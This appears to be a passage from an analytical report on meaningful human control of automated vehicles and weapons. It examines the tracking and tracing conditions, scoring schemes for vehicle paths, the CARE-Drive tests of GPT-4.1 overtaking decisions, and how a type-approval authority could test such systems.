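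Such a low bar would be useless for machines, because a car that ignored almost every pedestrian but braked for one in a fluorescent jacket would meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the requirement as covering "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". This is stricter than Fischer and Ravizza's wording and suits machines better, but somebody has to decide how broad the range should be.

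Coates and Swenson propose measuring degrees of reactivity by how far the situation would have to depart from the actual one before the person acted differently. By this measure, the car that brakes only for a pedestrian in a fluorescent jacket is less responsive than one that also brakes for a pedestrian in a dark coat. The measure could rank cars, but it doesn't set a minimum level of responsiveness.

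Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from people to machines by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act. They note that some philosophers and cognitive scientists already think human decisions involve more than the brain. On this view, a commander, a screen, some software and a weapon can form a single process, and the question is whether that whole process responds to reasons.

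### Following the facts

A process can't respond properly to reasons if it gets the facts wrong. For this part of the condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. They illustrate it with a tennis fan who watches Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and turns off the television, believing that Federer has won. Play resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and had good grounds, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

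Nozick's explanation is that knowing something takes more than having a true belief. Two conditionals must also hold:

- If it were not so, one would not believe it.
- If it were so, one would believe it.

The fan fails the first conditional, because they would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. A working thermometer satisfies similar conditionals, since its reading would have been different if the temperature had been different.

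Suppose a commander relies on a weapon's sensors to find out whether children are near a target. The sensors should report children if any were there, and should not if none were. This requirement also covers situations the sensors have not yet faced. A faulty sensor that never reports children would have a perfect record if the army had used it only in empty desert, but it would still fail the requirement because it would not report a child if one were there.

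Most specialists now reject the first conditional as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Their main objection concerns far-fetched deceptions. George can know that he has hands. But if a demon had taken his hands and were deceiving him about it, he would still believe that no such demon existed. Nozick's conditional therefore implies that George can't know he isn't the demon's handless victim, which is odd if he knows he has hands. This objection hardly matters for weapons or cars, because their sensors don't need to detect deceptions this far-fetched.

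Many philosophers prefer an alternative called safety, which is more relevant here. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby situations in which one holds it. Suppose a weapon can't detect children and is used only against warships far out at sea. Its report that there are no children on the water is safe, since there are none in any nearby situation, but it fails Nozick's conditional because the weapon would give the same report if children were there. An authority could therefore make the report safe in this sense by restricting where people use the weapon, whereas meeting Nozick's conditional requires a better sensor.

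Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Nozick's conditionals, but one of their practical suggestions fits a safety condition better. They say that a car that can't handle cyclists and pedestrians safely may still be under meaningful human control if the road layout, for instance separate lanes, keeps them out of its way. The car would still do the wrong thing if it met a cyclist, but it no longer meets any. The suggestion makes sense only if the condition applies to a limited set of nearby situations. The encyclopedia notes that "nearby" is vague, so someone has to choose that set.

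### The double demand

The system must respond to human reasons as well as facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine that the people near a target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, not children. The sensors should detect the difference, and if it changes what the commander has reason to do, the weapon's behaviour should change too.

Let *S* be the set of situations that the system has to handle. The condition can then be written as two demands:

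1. **Facts.** In enough of the situations in *S*, the system would register a morally relevant fact if it held, and would not register it if it did not.
2. **Reasons.** In enough of the situations in *S*, if the relevant human reasons clearly favoured a different action, the system would take that action.

The word "enough" is there because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems and say that, in practice, people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The table applies the two demands to the weapon from the farmer's case.

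| Change from an ordinary attack | Fact the system should register | Action the reasons favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle is a tractor | It is civilian | Holding fire |
| The crew have surrendered | They are no longer fighting | Holding fire |
| A full bus is passing the target | Civilians are within range | Waiting until it has gone |
| The two sides agree a ceasefire | Nothing at the target has changed | Holding fire |

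The ceasefire shows why the two demands are separate. A weapon might identify every vehicle perfectly and still attack after the ceasefire because nobody can call it back. The sensor-fused shell can't be called back once it is in the air. But its flight is short, so a regulator might reasonably leave a ceasefire during the flight out of *S*.

### Accurate for the wrong reason

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an image classifier to show how a system can perform well and still fail the tracking condition. The classifier learns from photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and it sorts new photographs without a mistake. But most of the wolf photographs it learned from had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so it had learned to detect snow.

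| | Snow in the background | No snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf | Answers "wolf" (right) | Answers "husky" (wrong) |
| Husky | Answers "wolf" (wrong) | Answers "husky" (right) |

This classifier would score 100 per cent on a test with 50 wolves in snow and 50 huskies on grass. On a test with 25 photographs of each animal against each background, it would score 50 per cent, no better than chance. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to answer "wolf" for wolves and not for huskies across many different backgrounds.

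The farmer's case weakens any safety standard that rests on a single error rate. Suppose every tractor in the weapon's trials was parked with a cold engine, and the weapon had learned to attack anything warm. The error rate from the trials would be correct, but it would be very little guide to the weapon's performance on a working farm. Testers need to include warm tractors and cold armoured vehicles to find out whether the weapon responds to the features that matter or to others that merely accompany them.

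Whether a system tracks the facts can also depend on what its users know. If a cockpit gauge always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is in the tank, a crew who know about the error can rely on the gauge, but a new crew unaware of it cannot. An inspector who examined only the gauge would miss this difference.

### Whose reasons, which reasons and how much

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave three matters open:

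- **Whose reasons.** The only restriction is that they must be human. A system need not always follow its operator, provided that it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others such as designers, programmers or legislators.
- **Which reasons.** They expect an automated car to obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's private interpretation of them. The car doesn't have to respond to the laws of war.
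- **How much responsiveness.** The same reason can demand more in one place than in another. A robot in a hospital should arguably be more sensitive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

*The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a notice from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, summarises an article in which Scott Robbins raises further questions. One is what the human controls, which might be the training data, the inputs or the outputs.

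These gaps are not oversights, because saying which reasons are relevant means saying which norms and values the system should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. For example, suppose an automated car waits behind a double-parked van because passing would mean crossing a solid white line. More testing wouldn't settle a disagreement between an inspector who says the car is tracking the law and another who says it is failing to track an obvious convention.

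### The proximity scale

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio have tried to order the candidate reasons on a scale. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes their example of a car that steers right. The driver intends to leave the motorway as part of a plan to go home and get to bed early, which serves the aim of doing well at work. All these reasons explain the same turn. The earlier reasons in this chain are *proximal*, which usually means they are simpler and closer in time to the car's movement, and the later ones are *distal*. The scale continues beyond the driver to the laws of the road and the aims of society.

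This ordering is useful because it connects kinds of reasons with the people who typically hold them. Immediate intentions usually belong to the driver, while the most distal reasons belong to legislators and the public. A designer who works through the scale is less likely to forget that a car can respond correctly to every pedal input and still fail to get the driver to the destination safely.

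Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also give a sample rule for resolving conflicts between reasons, described in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025). The car ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distal one and responds to the most proximal of those that remain. In their example, Lucy chooses to drive herself home and fails to slow down for an obstruction in the road. Her intention to keep going conflicts with the more distal aim of safety, so the car takes over and avoids a collision.

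The rule works for Lucy, but being distal doesn't make a reason more important. Suppose a passenger feels sick and the driver wants to slow down, although this would mean getting home too late for a football match. The plan to see the match is more distal than the intention to slow down, so under the rule the car would keep its speed. A designer could reverse the rule, but then the car would let Lucy hit the obstruction. The scale sorts reasons by how closely they bear on the car's movements, and someone still has to decide which should take priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this, and call the choice a normative question on which reasonable people and policy-makers may disagree.

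Kozlovski also objects that if each reason gets a "proximity value" that settles conflicts, designers need a common unit for weighing reasons, and often there isn't one. He imagines an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages, who has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. He thinks it would be absurd to give each consideration a number and calculate the best response. This objection applies when designers use the order of reasons to decide what the car should do, but not when they use the scale only to sort reasons, because one reason can be more distal than another without any unit of importance.

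### An unlawful attack under human control

A commander might use a weapon that she knows can't comply with the laws of war, in an unlawful attack that brings a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this weapon satisfies both of their conditions. It responds to the commander's reasons and to the features of the environment that she wants it to respond to.

They accept this result because they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. A knife used in a stabbing, for example, is under its owner's control. Their view is reasonable because people want meaningful human control so that someone can fairly be held responsible, and this commander is plainly guilty.

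Still, the result fits awkwardly with the rest of their account. They agree with critics that current robotic weapons fail the tracking condition, partly because these weapons can't follow the reasoning that international law requires. The same weapon would then seem to fail the condition when its commander wants to obey the law, but meet it when the commander doesn't. It is also unclear why a wish to gain an advantage by breaking the law should count as a relevant *moral* reason.

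A regulator can't certify that a weapon meets the tracking condition by examining the weapon alone, because the result depends on who uses it and for what purpose. A duty of meaningful human control also could not replace the existing laws of war, because a commander who deliberately used a weapon to commit a massacre could still meet that duty.

### Reasons people have and reasons people act on

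Veluwenkamp thinks much of the confusion comes from the word "reason". A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, and on an influential view it consists of a belief and a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, she has a motivating reason, but she has no normative reason if it isn't going to rain. Other writers on the tracking condition mostly discuss intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

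Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons. The condition owes part of its appeal to theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, and those theories wouldn't work with motivating reasons. A drug addict who can't resist the next dose acts on a strong desire for it and a true belief about how to get it. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would have control. But the addict can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping.

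Veluwenkamp doesn't discuss the unlawful attack, but on this reading the weapon fails the tracking condition in that case. The facts that make the attack unlawful are strong normative reasons against it, and the weapon doesn't respond to them. This removes the awkward result that a war crime can satisfy the condition. But the commander is as guilty as before, so someone would be clearly responsible without meaningful human control, and the tracking condition would no longer be necessary for responsibility.

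Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns whether the tracking condition can help to identify who is responsible. It depends on a distinction between two sorts of normative reason. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative, since it applies to me and not to a stranger. If I should visit her because it would create a certain amount of happiness, the reason is agent-neutral and applies to anyone who could create as much. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The argument runs as follows:

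1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the people in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to one person and not to another, so the tracking condition can't play that part.

Therefore the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. In the farmer's case, the fact that an attack would kill a civilian gives the commander, the engineers and the ministry all a reason to prevent it. Knowing that the weapon failed to respond to this fact doesn't help us choose among them.

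Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, and so reject a popular family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could drop the second premise and let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, and a good independent reason supports it. A car that obeys the speed limit tracks the reasons of the legislators who set the limit, yet nobody would hold those legislators responsible whenever such a car crashed.

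This approach would also suit a regulator, because tracking would become a standard for how the system behaves, while tracing would apply to the people around it. An inspector could test a car without having to find out what anyone was thinking.

Kozlovski doubts that normative reasons are enough. He imagines a gambling addict who tells an automated car to drive to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. Normative reasons weigh strongly against the trip, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. It seems fine for the car to refuse if a passenger tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. Veluwenkamp could reply that the passenger's right to choose where to go is itself a normative reason, and that this right doesn't extend to driving over other people's flower beds. That is plausible, but a designer would still need to know how much weight to give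 that right.

Kozlovski discusses a proposal for a *moral* operational design domain, which would set moral limits on what a system considers, much as the ordinary kind sets limits on roads and weather. It might forbid driving on lawns except in an emergency, and exclude passengers' destinations from the car's moral evaluation. This would deal with both the casino and the flower bed, because someone would have written down the answers in advance.

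Kozlovski's main criticism is that reasons often fail to settle what to do, even when all of them are normative. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either. The same could be true of the options when a system recommends which of two patients should receive an organ. In such cases, following the balance of reasons doesn't determine which option to choose.

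This is a serious problem for designers, whose system must recommend one patient or the other. It matters less for an authority that only wants to prevent wrongs. If good reasons support both patients, either recommendation is acceptable, and the authority can concentrate on ruling out bad reasons, such as a patient's race. It might also require the hospital to settle such cases the same way each time, so that nobody loses arbitrarily.

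Kozlovski also describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, which is how to get artificial intelligence to act on the right values. If that is right, a law that required systems to track all relevant moral reasons would oblige manufacturers to solve one of the hardest problems in the field, so a workable law would need a narrower requirement.

### The four questions

The table puts the four questions of enforceability to the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it.

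| Question | The condition as stated | What a legislator would have to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound? | Nobody in particular, since the condition describes a whole system of people, machines and surroundings | A named party, such as the manufacturer or the armed force |
| What conduct or property? | Responsiveness to the relevant human moral reasons | A list of reasons and the action that each one calls for |
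| What threshold? | A reasonable level that depends on the purpose | A pass mark for each type of situation |
| What evidence of breach? | None specified, although responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable | A set of test situations and a method of scoring |

A legislator could fill in the last column for a narrow task. For example, a rule might require the manufacturer of an automated car to show that the car gives way to people on a pedestrian crossing in at least 999 of 1,000 test runs, with varied light, weather and clothing. An authority could enforce that rule, but a car could pass and still fail to slow down when a ball rolls out between parked cars, which a careful driver would treat as a sign that a child may follow. A longer list of tests could include the ball but would still leave out other situations.

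It is hard to get evidence that a system responds even to the reasons on the list. A log records what a car did in the situations it met, but the tracking condition also covers what it would have done in others. An inspector therefore has to create those other situations on a test track or in a simulator, and needs an independent way of knowing what the people involved would have had reason to want.

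## Testing whether a vehicle's decisions track human reasons

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to make the tracking condition measurable. Much of their work concerns one situation from a video of a self-driving Tesla. The car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-way road. The other lane is empty, but crossing the double solid yellow lines is forbidden, so the car stays behind the cyclist for a long time, whereas a human driver might well overtake.

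### Scoring possible paths

The planning software in an automated car often generates several possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one by criteria such as length, smoothness and distance from obstacles. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, add a score for how well each path fits the reasons of particular people. With three people who have one reason each, the score of a path *T* is:

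*S*(*T*) = *B* × [*w*₁*F*₁(*T*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*T*) + *w*₃*F*₃(*T*)]

Each *F* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the path satisfies one person's reason, averaged over the moments of the path. If a person has several reasons, *F* is a weighted average of the scores for each reason. The weights *w* add up to 1 and set how much each person counts. The balance factor *B* is 1 when these weights are equal, shrinks as they become less equal, and is 0 if anyone's weight is 0.

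The three people in the cyclist case want different things:

- **The policymaker** wants the car in its own lane. The score falls gradually as the car moves further over the line.
- **The driver** wants to get on. The score falls once the car has been close behind the cyclist for too long.
- **The cyclist** wants space. The score falls as the car gets closer, and falls further the longer it stays close.

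Suryana (2026) assigns numbers to these functions in a doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. The driver tolerates 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, and the cyclist tolerates 5 seconds with a car within 8 metres. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path. In a simulation without this check, the car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With the check, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook and finished in 18 seconds.

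This example uses those functions and limits with invented positions. The car has already spent 12 seconds close behind the cyclist, and the planner scores each option at three moments, 2, 4 and 6 seconds ahead. If the car follows, it stays 7 metres back. If it overtakes, it is beside the cyclist at the first moment, and back in its lane and well ahead at the other two. The driver's score for following is *e* to the power (−0.2 × 4), or 0.45, at the first moment, because the car is then 4 seconds past the driver's limit. The score drops to 0.30 and 0.20 at the next two moments, averaging 0.32 over all three.

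| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Overtake 1 metre from the cyclist, 1 metre over the line | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Overtake 2 metres from the cyclist, 2 metres over the line | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The tighter overtake scores higher. Suryana and colleagues got a similar result when they simulated four paths: the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The example suggests this is because an extra metre of space takes the car further over the line, which lowers the policymaker's score noticeably. The extra metre hardly raises the cyclist's score, since the car is still far inside the 8-metre limit. For the wider gap to score higher overall, the cyclist's score would need more than 16 times the weight of the policymaker's. Yet when Suryana asked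 experts on automated vehicles to rank the three people, 12 of the 17 who did so put the cyclist first.

The functions also contain a loophole. The driver's score is 1 whenever the car is more than 12 metres from the cyclist, however long the journey takes. A car that dropped back to 13 metres would soon have a perfect score from all three people and beat every overtaking path, while its passenger travelled at the cyclist's 5 km/h. The driver's function was supposed to represent delay, but it measures distance from the cyclist. An authority that adopted the formula would have to check every function for faults like this, because manufacturers would have an incentive to find them.

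Somebody also has to choose the weights. Suryana and colleagues found that small changes in them can abruptly change which path scores highest, and they don't say which weights are right. In the worked example, the policymaker would need about 90 per cent of the weight before staying behind scored highest. The balance factor, *B*, doesn't help choose the weights, because it multiplies every path's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it could cause trouble if an authority set a minimum score. With 90 per cent of the weight on the policymaker, *B* is about 0.05, so a car designed to put the law first would fail almost any minimum.

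### How CARE-Drive works

Scoring paths requires a planner that reveals the paths it considered. Some newer driving systems rely on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Such a model can recommend a manoeuvre and give reasons for it, but those reasons may have had no effect on the decision. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests these models from the outside, by changing what a model is told and checking whether its decision changes.

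The model receives a dashboard view from a driving simulator and a written description of the scene. A cyclist is 10 metres ahead, riding at 13 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The model must choose whether to stay behind the cyclist or cross the solid lines to overtake.

In some runs, the instructions also include 13 human reasons that the researchers took from expert interviews. These are safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort, environmental impact, social appropriateness, fairness, cultural adaptation, public acceptance, interaction with other road users, vigilance, continuous vehicle control, and handing control back to the driver. The instructions always put avoiding physical harm first and give principles for weighing the other reasons when they conflict.

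The researchers used three versions of GPT-4.1. Newer models were already available, so the method matters more than the scores. They ran each setting 30 times because the same model can give different answers to the same question. In some instructions, they also told the model to reason step by step, or to work through each option as a separate branch before choosing. In the first test, the other lane was empty and the car had been waiting for 24 seconds.

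| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No human reasons | 0 of 30 overtook | 0 | 0 |
| 13 reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 13 reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| 13 reasons, separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model ever overtook without the reasons, however it was told to think. When given both the reasons and a reasoning method, the largest model overtook every time. The added text clearly made a difference, but the experiment doesn't show which part mattered, because the researchers always added all 13 reasons together. A single sentence saying that other considerations may sometimes outweigh the law might have had the same effect, but they didn't test this. They also accept that the model's behaviour doesn't show whether it used the reasons internally.

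The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 three scenes and asked for either a brief explanation or one with no length limit. In the second scene, the oncoming car was 8.5 seconds from a collision.

| Scene | Step by step, unlimited | Step by step, brief | Branches, unlimited | Branches, brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 15 of 30 overtook | 29 | 23 | 29 |
| Oncoming car | 9 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
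| Car behind, other lane empty | 5 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Alarmingly, with branches and unlimited explanations, the model overtook more often when a car was coming towards it than when the road was empty. Suryana and colleagues count the 28 overtakes as strong agreement with the experts, and chose the branching method for their main experiment partly because of them. But the experts had been shown an empty lane, and some approved of overtaking only if the lane was clear, so their answer can't simply be applied to a scene with an oncoming car.

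### What moved the decision

The main experiment kept the oncoming car and varied five factors: the time to collision, whether another car was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had waited, and whether the explanation had to be brief. This gave 120 combinations and 3,600 decisions. The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed the odds of overtaking (the chance of overtaking divided by the chance of staying behind).

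The table starts from a case with 1.7 seconds to collision, no car behind, no hurry, a 12-second wait and unlimited explanation. The estimated chance of overtaking in this case is 12.4 per cent.

| Single change | Odds of overtaking multiplied by | New chance of overtaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.5 seconds to collision | 20 | 74.3% |
| A car behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
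| A 24-second wait | 0.95 (not statistically significant) | 11.9% |
| Brief explanation | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The response to the time to collision makes sense, since a larger gap makes overtaking safer. But the length of the explanation had the largest effect on the odds, and it gives nobody a reason to overtake or stay behind. With 8.5 seconds to collision and the other factors unchanged, the researchers' equation predicts overtaking 74 per cent of the time with unlimited explanations and 4 per cent with brief ones. As with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, something irrelevant to the choice largely determines the answer.

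Unlimited explanations also took about 17 to 20 seconds to produce, far too slow for overtaking in traffic. When the researchers connected the model to a simulated car, they used brief explanations, which took about 4 to 6 seconds. The car then overtook on an empty road and stayed behind when another car was coming. But most of the sensitivity in the main experiment came from unlimited explanations, which the researchers didn't use for driving.

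Waiting time had no clear overall effect on overtaking. This is a problem for the claim that the model was tracking reasons, because a long wait is uncomfortable for the cyclist and frustrating for the driver, which are two of the main reasons to overtake. But the average could hide differences between settings. With brief explanations, overtaking became somewhat more common as the wait grew.

The vehicle was less likely to overtake when its passenger was in a hurry. Suryana and colleagues treat this as a failure to respond to efficiency, since studies find that human drivers take more risks when they are short of time. But what hurried drivers do isn't a good guide to what they have reason to do. No expert in the interviews ranked the passenger first, and an authority might welcome a car that doesn't take more risks when its passenger is late.

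It is also unclear how a car behind should affect the decision. Overtaking might be considerate because it lets the other driver make progress, or careless because it gives in to pressure. The model was inconsistent, since a car behind made overtaking more likely in the main experiment but much less likely in the earlier test with an empty lane. A change in behaviour counts as evidence of tracking only if someone has decided beforehand which change would be right.

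### When the right answer is illegal

CARE-Drive counts overtaking as the correct answer because, according to its authors, a clear majority of experts recommended it. The interviews are weaker evidence than this suggests. For *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked the experts what they expected the road users to do, and some volunteered a view about what the car should do. Suryana's thesis, which reports interviews with 18 experts, cites six who thought the car should overtake. Only one said it should stay behind, and that person was the only one with a background in automated vehicle law.

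Kozlovski takes the stricter view that a car should obey traffic law even if its passenger wouldn't mind ignoring a stop sign. The Delft group has itself treated legality as a moral matter. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) gives respecting regulations as its example of a moral reason that a car should follow.

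The same behaviour therefore gets opposite scores under the two answers. On the empty road, GPT-4.1 without the 13 reasons stayed behind in all 30 runs, which scores zero by the experts' answer and full marks by the strict one. With the reasons and step-by-step thinking, it overtook in all 30 runs, which reverses the scores. More runs would not settle which answer is right, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system must track.

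The experts' answer has some merit. The lines are there for safety, and if the other lane is clear, a car that stays behind a cyclist for a long time may make the cyclist less comfortable without making anyone safer. But the car may lack information about why the lines are there. They might mark a dip in the road that hides oncoming traffic, for example. A manufacturer's software could repeat a misjudgment in thousands of cars, whereas a human driver would make it in only one. A few experts' opinions also don't give an authority the legal basis it needs to approve a car that breaks the law.

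The strict answer is therefore the better default for an authority, and legislators can make exceptions where the law is too rigid. One of the experts told Suryana, Calvert and colleagues that British law lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in this situation. The cyclist in CARE-Drive rides at 13 km/h (about 8 mph), so if the expert is right, overtaking would be lawful in Britain when it is safe, and a car could follow both the law and the experts' advice.

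### What a type-approval authority could use

In type approval, an authority checks that a vehicle model meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could use their scores for this without seeing a manufacturer's source code. The authority would still need the candidate paths, or at least a record of the path the car took. CARE-Drive needs only the inputs and the decision, so it could also cover systems that don't produce a list of paths.

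An authority has to assess the car as sold, so it has little use for adding and removing the 13 reasons. It could make more use of CARE-Drive's method of changing one fact at a time and repeating the scene. For instance, an inspector could run the same overtaking scene with and without an oncoming car, which should affect the decision, and then change the cyclist's clothing, which should not. The authority would have to settle three things before running such a test.

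Someone with the authority to decide must set out what the car should do in each scene, including whether it may ever break a traffic rule. This reference answer can include more than one action. If a cyclist is slow enough that the car may lawfully overtake and the road is clear, overtaking and waiting might both be acceptable, but the car would still fail if it passed too close.

Both studies cover one manoeuvre, and in CARE-Drive five factors produced 120 combinations. Adding five more factors with two values each, such as whether it is raining or dark, would raise that to 3,840. The authority would have to choose which combinations matter most and obtain a reference answer for each, instead of reusing one from an easier scene. It should keep some combinations secret so that manufacturers can't tune their software to the test.

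**The pass mark.** Thirty successes out of 30 are limited evidence of reliability, because a system that fails one time in ten would still get a perfect result in about 4 per cent of such tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, an inspector would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. That is practical in a simulator but hardly on a test track. The authority might also set different pass marks for different mistakes, since waiting too long behind a cyclist is much less serious than pulling out in front of a car.

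The approval should apply only to the software and instructions that the authority tested. In CARE-Drive, asking for a shorter explanation cut overtaking in front of an oncoming car from 28 runs in 30 to none. Even a change that small in a routine update would require a new test.

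## The tracing condition and the person who must answer

An automated car could pass every test of its behaviour even if nobody knew when it would fail or accepted that they might have to answer for it. The tracing condition therefore requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects.

### Owning a decision

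The condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process behind an action be the person's own, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the ownership condition. People make a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which has three parts:

- They see that their decisions have effects in the world.
- They see that others may have moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of those effects.
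- They base both views on their evidence in an appropriate way.

Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random process, so they are responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing, by contrast, may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons belong to whoever did the brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue similarly that a machine isn't under *human* control if nobody involved understands and endorses what it does, however intelligent and responsive it is.

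### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at that moment. We still hold the driver responsible, because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. Their responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the driver would have made no such choice and would have an excuse.

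Philosophers mostly use tracing to connect different actions of one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to several people and the machines they use, with an example from aviation. Collision avoidance systems can steer one aircraft away from another. Pilots can override these systems but normally defer to them in split-second emergencies. Before flying, a pilot should check, or have somebody else check, that the aircraft will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this and later can't prevent a collision may be responsible for it, much as the drunk driver is.

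But the pilot must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did the checks properly and the fault lay in the design, responsibility traces back to the designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult for users. This requirement is one of the easier parts of their account to turn into law, since an inspector could test compliance by trying to carry out the checks.

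The word "tracing" is slightly misleading. In the drunk driver's case, tracing leads back to a bad choice, but the tracing condition requires only a person with the right understanding. In the farmer's case, where an approved weapon kills a man on a tractor, the commander might know the weapon's error rate and accept that people may blame them for its mistakes. The commander would then meet the condition and could answer for the death, but may still have done nothing wrong.

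Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want the condition to prevent harm by ensuring that someone is always able and motivated to act before something goes wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts even more weight on prevention and describes the task as closing a control gap rather than finding someone to blame.

### When two people have half each

The same person must meet both halves of the condition at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one does. The programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs, but they overrate the weapon because they have too little training or experience. Nobody intends any misuse, and together they have all the necessary understanding,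 but no one person both foresees the failure and thinks it is their job to prevent it.

This verdict depends on how one reads the condition, whose full wording covers anyone who "understands or is in the position to understand" both the system and their own responsibility for it. The programmers could easily work out that people might blame them, so on a generous reading they meet both requirements. The commanders might also be in a position to understand the weapon if they have access to its manual. To get the result that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want, the condition must require people to be actually aware of their responsibility and to have a better opportunity to understand the system than access to an unread manual.

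Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, find a similar split in three real crashes:

- In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry's trailer and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver.
- In Arizona in March 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian six seconds before hitting and killing her. Its emergency braking was disabled, it was not designed to alert the driver to brake, and the driver was distracted.
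- In California in May 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car.

The drivers should have realised that others might hold them responsible, since their role was to pay attention and intervene. But Calvert and colleagues doubt that the drivers understood how well the car could react, or how badly people react after watching a machine drive for a long time. The designers did understand the limits, which Tesla had described in its manual. According to Calvert and colleagues, however, the designers fell short in recognising that others might hold them responsible, because many companies use disclaimers to shield themselves from legal and moral consequences.

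The argument about the drivers is stronger than the one about the designers. A company that writes a disclaimer probably knows that people may blame it, and is trying to avoid the consequences. It may think the blame would be unfair, but that is a disagreement about who is responsible. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a designer failed to recognise their responsibility, rather than recognised it and publicly denied it.

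Calvert and colleagues also make the knowledge part of the tracing condition more demanding. They require both *know-that*, a thorough grasp of what the system does, and *know-how*, the capacity to use it correctly. For example, a psychologist who studies inattention might know exactly why drivers fail to take over in time but still take over too late when driving.

### The evaluation cascade

Simeon Calvert and other researchers devised the evaluation cascade to score how far the people around a system meet the tracing condition. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, an assessor looks at four aspects in order:

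- **A.** The exercise of operational control, such as steering and braking.
- **B.** The involvement of a human.
- **C.** The person's ability to understand and use the system.
- **D.** The person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

The assessor gives each person a score for each aspect on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, and keeps the highest score for each aspect. The assessor then works down the list, carrying forward the lowest of these scores so far. The number left after D is the final score:

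final score = min(highest A, highest B, highest C, highest D)

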